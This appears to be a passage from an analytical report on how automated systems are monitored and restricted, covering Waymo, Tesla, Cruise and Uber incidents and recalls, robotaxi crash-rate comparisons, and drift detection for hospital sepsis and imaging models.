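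Agreement rates are more informative at this scale. If physicians' true rate of agreement with Nolla's prescriptions were only 90%, the company would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95% agreement on 100 prescriptions. But agreement measures only whether a physician would have made the same choice on the same information. If the patient forgot to mention a new drug, the software and the physician can agree and both be wrong. The harm from a 90-day renewal may also appear long after the review.

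Doctronic's software makes the same recommendation whether or not a physician checks it, so evidence from the strict phase carries over better than a record of slow driving does for a car. This holds only while the software stays the same. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would make it more useful, but it would then approve cases it had previously judged doubtful, which the earlier 91% agreement rate doesn't cover.

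The last phase is the weakest at catching rare errors. Suppose the software makes 10 dangerous mistakes in 10,000 renewals. A random 5% sample has a 60% chance of missing all 10, and a 10% sample has a 35% chance. Nolla plans to review every case that involves a side effect, which would help with mistakes that patients notice and report. Sampling drugs like flecainide more heavily would direct physicians' time to the renewals where a mistake could do the most damage.

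## The record on the road

Automated cars have a much longer public record than prescribing software, partly because US companies must report crashes and safety defects to NHTSA. It includes several cases in which a car encountered a condition it couldn't handle. In nearly all of them, the car's own limits failed or took effect too late, and the company or a regulator imposed an effective limit hours to months later.

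| Case | What the car missed or mishandled | Limit that followed | Who imposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | A pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | Halt to testing | Uber and Arizona |
| Cruise, 2023 | A pedestrian under the car | Loss of driverless permits | California |
| Tesla, from 2023 | Cameras degraded by glare, fog or dust | Software update, no known restriction | Tesla |
| Waymo, power outage, 2025 | Dark traffic lights across a city | Overnight halt to service | Waymo |
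| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | Buses still loading or unloading | Software recall | Waymo, during an NHTSA investigation |
| Waymo, floods, 2026 | Water too deep to cross | Weather limits, then a halt in four cities | Waymo |
| Waymo, freeways, spring 2026 | Closed ramps and lanes | Halt to freeway driving | Waymo |
| Waymo, freeways, November 2026 | Closed lanes and a police roadblock | Freeway ban in California, pause elsewhere | California and Waymo |

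### Warnings that came too late

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was then roughly 110 metres away, travelling at about 70 km/h, and with the brakes assumed in the earlier examples it needed less than 50 metres to stop.

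The software had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It kept reclassifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or an other object, and discarded the record of her earlier movement each time, so it did not predict that she would cross in front of the car. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited another second before acting because Uber's engineers had added a delay to stop false alarms from causing hard braking. The safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber halted its tests, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test there.

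Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system, so it also relies on a person who may not be ready to take over. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and relying on cameras alone, it added a "degradation detection system", a runtime monitor meant to warn the driver when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras.

NHTSA began investigating that monitor in October 2024, after reports of four crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) raised the count to nine, including one in November 2023 that killed a pedestrian. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA learned of crashes beyond the original four from Tesla's answers, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

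An alert that late is almost useless. Suppose a car travelling at 108 km/h alerts its driver two seconds before impact, 60 metres from the obstacle. A driver who brakes after 1.5 seconds has 15 metres left, and even hard braking at 8 m/s² only cuts the impact speed to about 92 km/h.

Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. The company told investors in April 2025 that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the glare problem. In March 2026 NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had released this or which cars had it.

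There may have been more than nine crashes. Tesla said limitations in its internal data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes these could have led to under-reporting. The investigation covers about 2.4 million cars, but nobody outside Tesla knows how far they have driven on FSD in fog or glare, so the crash count does not give a failure rate.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it decides whether to seek a recall. In July it sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. It asked how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert FSD switches off. It also requested counts of correct and false detections for two versions of the monitor. With these answers,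 the agency could calculate all four measures of a monitor's performance: missed detections, false alarms, detection delay and time left to act.

Two other questions concern possible trade-offs. NHTSA asked how Tesla has reduced false braking in poor visibility since April 2023, and whether this caused more missed detections. It also asked why Tesla changed the alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime, without which drivers notice the alert only if they look at the screen.

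The letter also lists public statements by Tesla, such as a post on X that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes such a claim has less reason to watch the road in a snowstorm. NHTSA requested everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

### Moving again too soon

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her too, and stopped with her underneath. Stopping was the right response, and the taxi should have stayed where it was.

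Cruise had programmed its cars to clear the road after some collisions so that they wouldn't block traffic. The software classified this crash as a side impact and had lost track of the pedestrian. The car therefore pulled over, dragging her about six metres at up to 12 km/h. Engineers who later reviewed the crash for Cruise's lawyers found that one of the car's side cameras still had part of her legs in view.

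Pulling over requires a clear path, and Cruise's software treated the absence of a detected pedestrian as evidence that the path was clear. After a collision, the software should treat the path as blocked until a sensor or a person has checked it. Staying put for ten minutes would have delayed other drivers and possibly an ambulance, but that delay is minor compared with the risk of moving.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because it found that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator, according to a paper for the California State Assembly. Cruise also halted its driverless cars in other states and recalled 950 vehicles to change what they do after a collision. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi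 business in December 2024.

Waymo's cars made a less harmful version of the same mistake around school buses. In the US, drivers generally have to stay stopped until the bus turns off its flashing red lights and pulls in its stop arm. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus could set off again before this happened. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* describes a letter in which the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 incidents. The evidence came from cameras on the district's buses that record passing vehicles, not from Waymo's system, which won't log an error when it wrongly classifies a bus as finished unloading.

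Waymo had updated all the affected cars by the time it filed the recall in December 2025, but the update may not have worked. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened a query into the recall in November 2026. A Reuters story in Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), puts the number of cars at nearly 3,000 and reports that most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed the fix.

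Confirming that a fix for a rare error works takes a lot of data. If a car wrongly passes one bus in 1,000, it would take about 3,000 encounters without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen at all. A large fleet can collect that many quickly, but they count as evidence only if someone checks each one against a clear definition of a violation. In an earlier request for information, NHTSA gave Waymo a definition that covers the time from when the bus starts to extend its stop arm until passengers have finished getting on or off.

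Another Waymo recall, from November 2026, concerns police hand signals. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. An instruction to stop should still apply when a lorry hides the officer, and the car should wait for a new signal or ask for help. Waymo completed an update on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

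### Too many requests for help at once

Remote help can be delayed when many cars request it at once. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker first. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledged that a spike in requests created a backlog, so some cars waited for answers and added to the congestion. The company suspended service that evening and resumed it the next day.

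An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 400 cars are on the road and ten remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request. On a normal day, each car sends one request per half hour of driving, which keeps about seven workers busy. During a blackout, each car sends one after every five minutes of driving.

The ten workers can still answer only 20 requests a minute. With 400 cars, each car gets an answer once every 20 minutes, so it drives for five minutes and waits for 15. At any moment, about 300 of the 400 cars are standing still, many of them at junctions. The company would need about 36 workers to prevent the queue, since ten can serve only about 110 cars without one.

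Each of these requests is reasonable in isolation. But staffing based on ordinary days assumes that cars request help at different times for different reasons, so it fails when a blackout causes them all to request help at once. A blackout can also overload the mobile networks that the cars need to reach the remote workers.

Waymo's main remedy was to loosen its confirmation checks, which it said it had introduced out of caution early in its deployment. The company said it would now give cars information about power outages so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This seems right for a situation the cars can mostly handle, although it removes a check on each crossing. An operator could also limit the fleet by sending idle cars to park as soon as the queue starts to grow. It would have to do this early, because a car can't easily leave a junction once traffic has closed in around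 it.

### Slowing down for a flood

In the flood cases, the cars detected the hazard but responded too weakly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car on a faster road might slow down but not stop when it detected a flooded lane that could be impassable. Slowing down is a sensible response to fog, but it doesn't help much with deep water because the car still drives in.

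Waymo tightened its weather-related limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix. All 3,791 affected cars had these interim measures by 20 April 2026, according to a letter from NHTSA. The measures proved insufficient, and a month later SFist (2026) reported that Waymo had suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas.

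Suspending service across a whole city is crude, because most of its streets may be dry. But it works even if the cars cannot judge the depth of water, which is hard to do from above the surface. The company can base the decision on a weather forecast, so it doesn't depend on the cars' cameras or lidar.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's most persistent problem of 2026 was cars driving into freeway construction zones. The first incidents were in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made improvements. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes with active construction.

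In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says that in the May incidents its cars either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Better detection would not fix the second problem, because a car that recognises a closed lane may still enter it to avoid a slow lorry if its software ranks the lorry as the greater danger.

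Waymo took its cars off freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, and filed a recall in June. According to the amended report that NHTSA published in July, new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be inside one. The slowdown is a regime-dependent constraint that takes effect without confirmation that the car is in a zone. It reduces the harm after a car has entered a zone but does not keep the car out. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made remote workers better able to help.

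By 29 June, every car capable of driverless operation had the new software. According to its filing, Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, though *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), a local news report, dates the return to late July. The later date may refer to rides for the public.

The fix did not prevent further incidents. According to Rivers, Waymo's later recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The last three probably involved the cars that entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates that event to 5 November, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places it in the previous week. A day after the Burlingame event, a Waymo car tried to overtake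 police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and Rivers reports that it briefly drove onto the shoulder.

On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. It called the company's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that incidents had continued despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions. To have the ban lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. The cars can still carry passengers on surface streets, so the ban in effect restricts their operational domain, with the restriction imposed by a regulator instead of the car's software.

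Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other freeway markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. According to Potter, the company continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. On 19 November, Waymo filed the recall over hand signals and another over closed freeway lanes. It had no permanent remedy for the closed-lane problem when it filed, so the freeway pause is the interim fix.

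News reports give different sizes for these recalls, partly because each recall covers a different set of vehicles.

| Recall | Filed | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded lanes | May 2026 | 3,791 |
| Freeway construction zones | June 2026 | 3,871 |
| Closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 |
| Manual traffic control | November 2026 | 4,488 |

The June recall covered only cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a driver. According to Rivers, both November recalls cover the fifth and sixth generations and apparently the entire fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gives 3,871 cars for November, but NHTSA confirmed that figure for the June recall, so the report probably reused it. Most of these cars appear in several recalls, so adding up the rows would count them more than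 once.

The filings and news reports describe 24 entries into closed ramps, lanes or construction zones, 15 of them on three days. This clustering is more revealing than the number of cars, because human drivers who misread a set of cones mostly do so independently, while a fleet running the same software is likely to make the same mistake at the same place until somebody intervenes.

This also means that once one car drives in among construction workers, the company could close that stretch of freeway to the rest of the fleet within minutes. Waymo's improved handling of planned closures may work partly like this, but seven such entries in one day in May and three in one day in November suggest that one car's mistake did not reliably keep others from repeating it.

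Waymo said that nobody reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane events behind the November recall. Eleven entries without a collision are still statistically compatible with a chance of collision as high as 24% per entry. The true figure is surely much lower, but the DMV could not have learned it from these events, and waiting for more would have put construction workers at risk.

### Waymo's crash rates against human drivers

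According to figures Potter cites, Waymo's cars have had 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over the miles the cars have driven with no person at the wheel.

Kusano and colleagues at Waymo described the method in 2025, when the fleet had covered 56.7 million such miles. The crash counts come from reports that companies must send to NHTSA, and Waymo supplies the mileage. The human benchmark comes from police crash reports and estimates of total traffic in the same areas. The researchers adjust the benchmark to match the places where Waymo drives most, since a mile in central San Francisco is more dangerous than one in a quiet suburb. They count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

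Another adjustment corrects for crashes that are not reported to the police. Waymo has to report even minor injuries, whereas NHTSA estimates that police records miss about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes. If the 82% figure includes this correction, it would be about 74% without it, which is still a large difference.

Insurance data also favor Waymo. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer liability claims for injuries than human drivers. Claims depend partly on who was at fault, so they measure something slightly different from crash counts. Waymo employees worked on both studies, and independent researchers can check the crash reports more easily than the mileage.

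Waymo has had so few serious crashes that a few more could change the 95% figure. If human drivers would have had 60 over the same distance, a 95% reduction means that Waymo had three, and three more would lower the reduction to 90%. Waymo's mileage is too small to show how its cars compare with human drivers on deaths. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles per traffic death, so human drivers would average only two or three deaths over 200 million miles.

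A common complaint is that the human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It is a fair basis for judging whether robotaxis reduce harm in a city as it is now, but it doesn't show whether they drive better than a careful, sober person. Waymo compared its car with an attentive driver after the car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica in January 2026. The company said the child had run out from behind a parked SUV, and that the car braked from about 27 km/h to under 10 km/h before the impact. It estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 23 km/h. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating the crash.

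The comparison is weakest for unusual conditions. Human drivers' records include storms, floods and blackouts, while Waymo can take its cars off the road when conditions get bad. Doing so prevents crashes, but it also removes some of the hardest miles from Waymo's record. Waymo's 2025 benchmarks also covered surface streets but not freeways, so they offer little guidance on the roads that California closed to the company.

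Crash rates also omit dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. The construction-zone entries covered by the November recall added nothing to Waymo's crash count, and neither did the school buses that its cars passed without hitting anyone. Crash rates also leave out the delay when a stalled car holds up an ambulance. Crashes per million miles alone would have given no reason for the DMV's order.

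A fairer measure of performance in these conditions would be errors per encounter, such as illegal passes per 1,000 stopped school buses or entries per 1,000 closed lanes. Waymo could estimate these rates from its camera recordings and maps, though it would need outside reports to catch mistakes its cars did not detect. Regulators could then compare the rates before and after each software update. Currently, they learn that a fix has failed when a school district or the highway patrol sees another violation.

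## The record in hospitals

No public register comparable to NHTSA's crash reports covers the risk scores that hospitals use. Most of what outsiders know comes from hospitals that tested a model on their own patients and published the results. The Epic sepsis model has one of the longest records of such tests.

### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019, counting any score of 6 or more as an alert.

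| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Clinicians had already given timely antibiotics to 660 of the 843 patients it correctly flagged, so the alerts could have sped up treatment for at most 183.

The AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the gap. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. A model can do well on that definition by detecting signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis. The Michigan team excluded scores generated after the clinician intervened.

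The low figure is therefore not evidence of drift, although people often cite it that way. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that declined over time and found only 7% of sepsis cases. The Michigan study measured no decline, and the model found 33% of cases. The 7% refers to the 183 patients whom the model flagged and whom clinicians had not treated in time.

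### Switching off the alerts in April 2020

Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call the alerts spurious and say the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A co-author chaired the hospital committee that decided to pause the alerts.

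Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. Between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363.

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but that explains only part of the increase. Even if none of the patients who stayed away would have triggered an alert, 953 alerts a day among 6,634 patients would be 14%, and the actual share was 21%. The other 410 alerts a day came from patients who were new or sicker than before. The study did not test accuracy, so it is not known how many of these alerts were wrong.

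Simply tracking the share of patients with an alert might have caught the problem slightly sooner than the nurses did. Across the 24 hospitals, that share was 9% or 10% in each of the eight weeks before the first case, then passed 15% about two weeks after it. A single hospital's figures fluctuate more, but a jump of that size would still stand out.

The pause was not permanent, since Michigan was using the first model's alerts again by the time it installed the second version in 2024.

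### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new model that each hospital can tune on its own records. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had tuned it first.

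| Health system | AUROC | Alert score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

On the same patients, the original model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so the new model is clearly better. The new model's performance also varies a lot between hospitals. If a hospital with patients like Michigan's used Emory's alert score of 37, it would miss far more than 40% of cases.

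The last column matters because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores in the first hour if there is no blood count yet, and the evaluation left out patients who already met the definition of sepsis by then. At Michigan, an alert score that catches 60% of the tested cases catches about 42% when those patients are included.

The alerts also remain a burden. If staff responded to every score above the threshold, they would have to check between 21 and 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis in the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces their number but does not make them more accurate.

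Performance may vary as much between hospitals as between versions of the model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the first model with AUROCs from 0.47 (worse than guessing) to 0.83. A good result at one hospital is therefore weak evidence of how the model will perform on another hospital's patients.

### What a hospital can monitor

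Hospitals can track five kinds of signal, and each has a blind spot.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | New equipment, different patients | A change in what the same inputs imply | Days to weeks |
| Predicted risks | Input changes that affect the model | The same | Days to weeks |
| Alert rate | Too much work for staff | Whether the alerts are right | Days |
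| Calibration | Risks that are too high or too low | Errors that cancel out between groups | Until outcomes are known |
| Accuracy against outcomes | Missed cases and false alarms | Cases that treatment prevented | Until outcomes are known |

A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 have the event. Calibration can go wrong while AUROC stays the same. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) warn in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* that a new scanner or a software update can cause this in a model that reads images.

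Small case counts make a decline in performance hard to detect. Al-Horani and Tadesse propose a review when AUROC falls by more than 5%, for example from 0.80 to below 0.76. A hospital with 1,000 admissions a month, 50 of them sepsis cases, can measure a month's AUROC only to within about 0.075. It would get false alarms in many months when performance had not changed, and could easily miss a real 5% decline.

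Models degrade in different ways over time. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* took a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied it to patients from 2017 to 2019. Per 100 patients, the model missed one more of the 11 with sepsis and wrongly flagged seven more of the 89 without it. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found no significant difference in AUROC between years for three risk models, but the calibration of two of them, for delirium and sepsis, shifted. A hospital may be able to correct a shift in calibration by adjusting the predicted risks, without retraining the model.

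### When treatment changes the outcome

A useful alert changes patients' outcomes, so outcomes are a less trustworthy signal than they appear. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would develop sepsis without an alert. The score flags 80 of them and 90 of the other patients. If early antibiotics prevent sepsis in half of the 80, the records will match the second column below.

| | Without treatment | As recorded |
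|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 80 of 170 (47%) | 40 of 170 (24%) |
| Sepsis cases that the score flagged | 80 of 100 (80%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The score is as good as before, but it now appears worse. If treatment prevented sepsis in all 80, the score would appear to catch no cases. If everyone ignored the score, its measured detection rate would stay at 80%.

Alerts can also make a score look better than it is. In the four-system evaluation, a patient counted as having sepsis only if they had signs of organ dysfunction and clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt both orders. If 30 of the 90 false alarms in the example led to cultures and antibiotics for patients whose organs were failing for another reason, those 30 would count as correct alerts. Wong and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They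 found no change in the recorded sepsis rate after the switch to the new model, which is somewhat reassuring, but the old model had been prompting the same orders for years.

The effects of alerts could be large. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with alerts, though this association may partly reflect other improvements in care. Using one model can also make the data less reliable for another. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation with intensive-care records in which acting on predictions of kidney injury or death impaired both the model in use and others.

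The cleanest remedy is to calculate scores for some patients without showing staff the scores, so that the alerts cannot affect treatment. Finlayson and colleagues recommend such a silent period before a model goes live in a new setting. It is harder to arrange later, and the four health systems could not test both Epic models silently because they depended on the alerts for patient care. Randomly withholding alerts for a few patients would also work, but it is hard to justify if doctors believe the alerts save lives.

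### Seven hospitals in Toronto

A monitor that needs no outcomes avoids this problem and gives an earlier warning. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) built one using records of 143,049 patients on the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They trained it on data from 2010 to 2018 and tested it on data from 2019 and 2020.

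The monitor compares the model's outputs for two groups of patients, such as last year's and this fortnight's. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which rests on a function k that measures how similar two outputs are:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are outputs for random patients from the old group, and y and y′ are outputs for random patients from the new group. If the groups have the same distribution, outputs are as similar between groups as within them, and the result is zero. A statistical test then determines whether the measured value is too large to attribute to chance.

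The researchers tested shifts that hospitals actually face:

- Age made a difference, with larger shifts for younger groups. Sex did not.
- Patients who arrived from nursing homes or other acute-care hospitals produced a shift.
- A model trained at academic hospitals transferred well to community hospitals, but the reverse caused a shift.
- Two hospitals adopted a more sensitive troponin test, a marker of heart damage, without causing a detectable shift. Changes in how often one hospital ordered two other blood tests did cause shifts, after which AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12.
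- The pandemic as a whole produced no detectable shift, but a rolling 14-day window picked one up in April 2020, during the first wave.

The pandemic result shows how much the choice of time window matters, because averaging over many months hid a change that was obvious on the wards.

They then simulated a system that retrained the model whenever the monitor raised an alarm, which worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. The best version used the most recent 60 days of data. Longer training made the model lose older patterns.

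The study is reasonable evidence that updating the model helped, but the reported size of the benefit is hard to believe. The paper reports that updating raised AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with leaving the model unchanged. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model must have scored 0.56 or less, hardly better than guessing. Elsewhere in the paper, the model scores between 0.75 and 0.87 for the main groups of diseases, and other training strategies gain 0.04 or 0.05. A misplaced decimal point would explain the figure, but readers can't check because the text doesn't give either model's AUROC for the period.

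The team also seems to have chosen the settings using the same 18 months of data it used to measure the gain, which would make the gain look larger than it is. A monitor of outputs can miss concept shift, as when a new treatment halves deaths among patients who look the same on admission as earlier patients did.

### Changed images and lost accuracy

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) directly compared monitoring a classifier's inputs with monitoring its performance. It used 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group near Toronto, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. The classifier looked for 14 kinds of abnormality, and its average AUROC barely changed during the first wave. A monitor that combined image features with the classifier's outputs detected the shift in the data, with some delay.

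Kore and colleagues correctly conclude that performance is a poor indicator of drift. But a hospital mostly cares about drift because it might harm performance, and here it apparently did not. The alarm justified a closer look, because an average over 14 findings can hide a serious decline in one of them, but it did not justify switching the classifier off.

Detection also took a lot of images. The monitor could detect a 40% increase in the proportion of men with 4,000 X-rays in each group, but with 500 it could not detect even that. A large hospital takes 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one may need months.

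In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) show that a monitor can raise an alarm over a change that has no effect on a classifier's outputs. A classifier's last step turns internal features h into outputs z = Wh + b, where W and b are fixed. If a change δ satisfies Wδ = 0, adding it to h changes no output. The researchers looked at five outputs computed from 1,024 features, so 1,019 independent directions of change had no effect on those outputs. They then made six changes that met a stricter condition, preserving all of the classifier's outputs and not only those five. A monitor of the features raised an alarm for all six changes, while a monitor of the outputs raised none.

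They also altered images in 30 ways, such as blurring, darkening and rotating them. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. The average change in predicted probability best tracked the loss of accuracy in the probabilities, but a feature-based measure best tracked the loss of AUROC. A hospital therefore has to decide which harm it wants to detect before choosing a monitor. The alterations were artificial, and neither classifier reached the quality standard the researchers had set in advance, so the percentages would differ in a real clinic.

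### A new scanner or more disease

After an alarm, a hospital still has to work out the cause, because the right correction for one cause can be harmful for another. If the disease has become more common and nothing else has changed, there is a simple correction. Multiply each patient's odds by

[π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)],

where π is the proportion of patients with the disease. Corrections of this type can work very well. In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, a similar adjustment, based on disease rates in the training data, cut the average gap between predicted and actual rates from 25 percentage points to 1.4.

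Suppose a new scanner makes healthy lungs look slightly cloudy, and the average predicted risk rises from 10% to 20% although the disease is no more common. If the hospital concludes that the disease rate has doubled, it will multiply everyone's odds by 2.25. A patient whose true risk is 10%, but whose predicted risk is already 20% because of the scanner, then gets a predicted risk of 36%, so the correction increases the error from 10 percentage points to 26. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns of this mistake and proposes a method that uses both image features and model outputs to identify whether disease rates, the images, or both have changed.

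Mistaking a real change in patients for a change in equipment is just as bad. Roschewitz and colleagues correct for a new scanner by matching the distribution of predictions to the old one. During a real outbreak, that correction would erase the rise in predicted risk that doctors most need to see. Often the easiest safeguard is to call the radiology department and ask whether anyone has changed the equipment.

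### A simulation at two NHS trusts

Few hospitals have the staff to build such monitors for every product they buy. In a federated service, software at each hospital analyses the data locally and sends only summary figures to a shared dashboard. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this approach at two trusts in the UK's National Health Service (NHS), using old chest X-rays and two commercial AI products. Some of the researchers work for the company that sells the platform.

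At the first trust, the system flagged 78 of 898 X-rays as unusual, and about 90% of these had a quality problem such as poor positioning. Finding such images would help a radiology department, but the result provides little evidence about drift, because the researchers had set the threshold so that roughly a tenth of these same 898 images would exceed it.

The system also tracked how often each product reported each finding, using cumulative sums like those described earlier for camera frames. Each finding had two charts, one to detect reporting too often and one to detect reporting too rarely, and each chart had about a 5% chance of a false signal. The system raised signals for four findings. Ten findings would produce about one false signal on average, so some of the four may be due to chance.

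Luis and colleagues also measured how often human readers accepted the AI's report. At the first trust, the rate stayed near 72% over ten sessions. At the second, it rose from about 71% to 83%, as estimated by a statistical model. The readers at the second trust were trainee radiologists who fitted the sessions around clinical work, while those at the first were experienced radiographers with time set aside. The trainees may have grown tired and stopped checking, or they may have learned when the AI was right. The researchers could not tell which, because they had no correct answers for the X-rays. Each trust had only four readers, and no reader individually crossed the threshold for a confirmed change.

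The platform deleted raw data after 30 days, so the second trust's data on images and findings were gone before the team could analyse them. A hospital investigating harm to a patient would often start after such data had been deleted.

### Who does the monitoring

Surveys suggest that many hospitals check their models in some way. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) reports that about 65% of hospitals used predictive models in 2023. Of those, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own patients, but only 44% had tested them for bias. A federal survey for 2024 found that about four in five hospitals with such models evaluated them in some way after deployment.

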